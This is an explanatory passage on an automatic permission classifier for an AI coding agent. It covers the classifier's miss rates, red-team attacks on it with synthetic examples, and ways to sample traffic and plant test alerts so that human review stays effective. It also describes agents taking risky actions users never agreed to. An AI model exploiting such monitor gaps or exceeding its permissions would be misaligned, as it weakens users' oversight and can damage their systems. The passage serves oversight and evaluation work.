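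It may be better to ask users when they have information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, may not mean that it can overwrite the project's shared history. The user could answer "Do you want to overwrite the shared history?" in seconds. Asking would mean more prompts, though, and nobody has shown that people would read these.

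Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

### Who notices the classifier's mistakes?

Users once saw every risky command, even if they rarely read it. With automatic blocking, they may never learn of a false alarm, and a missed risk produces no alert. Some users still monitor the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They can do so only while they are at the screen, and auto mode makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours.

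Outside testers can find some of the gaps. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic reported, partly because the classifier did not check some file edits. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and kept a set that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

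A company can also sample its own traffic. This works well for measuring false alarms, because a reviewer can take a few hundred blocked actions and count the harmless ones. Misses are much harder to find. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of these, only about one allowed action in 5,900 is a miss. A reviewer sampling at random would have to check about 59,000 allowed actions to find ten misses, which would take almost 2,000 hours at two minutes each.

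Sampling the actions the classifier was unsure about would be more efficient. Anthropic's first stage flags many actions that its second stage then clears. Based on the company's published error rates, these cleared actions are about 8% of all actions but contain roughly 60% of the misses, and about one in 780 of them is dangerous. Some random sampling is still necessary because the first stage also misses some dangerous actions. Both kinds of sampling require records, but Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

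Planted test alerts measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's altered prompt is a good example because it could do no harm and the testers didn't know what to look for. A company that still relies on approval prompts could plant commands at random points in its employees' sessions. To detect a fall as large as the one Anthropic reported, from 17% to 5%, it would need roughly 100 early in sessions and 100 late. The same people should get both, so that people who click through quickly don't distort the comparison.

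Tests like these can also help distinguish lapses in judgment from neglect. After a reviewer approves a planted command, the system could prompt them to describe what it would have done. Reviewers who have no idea had stopped reviewing, while those who can describe it made a decision, perhaps a bad one, and may need better information about the risk.
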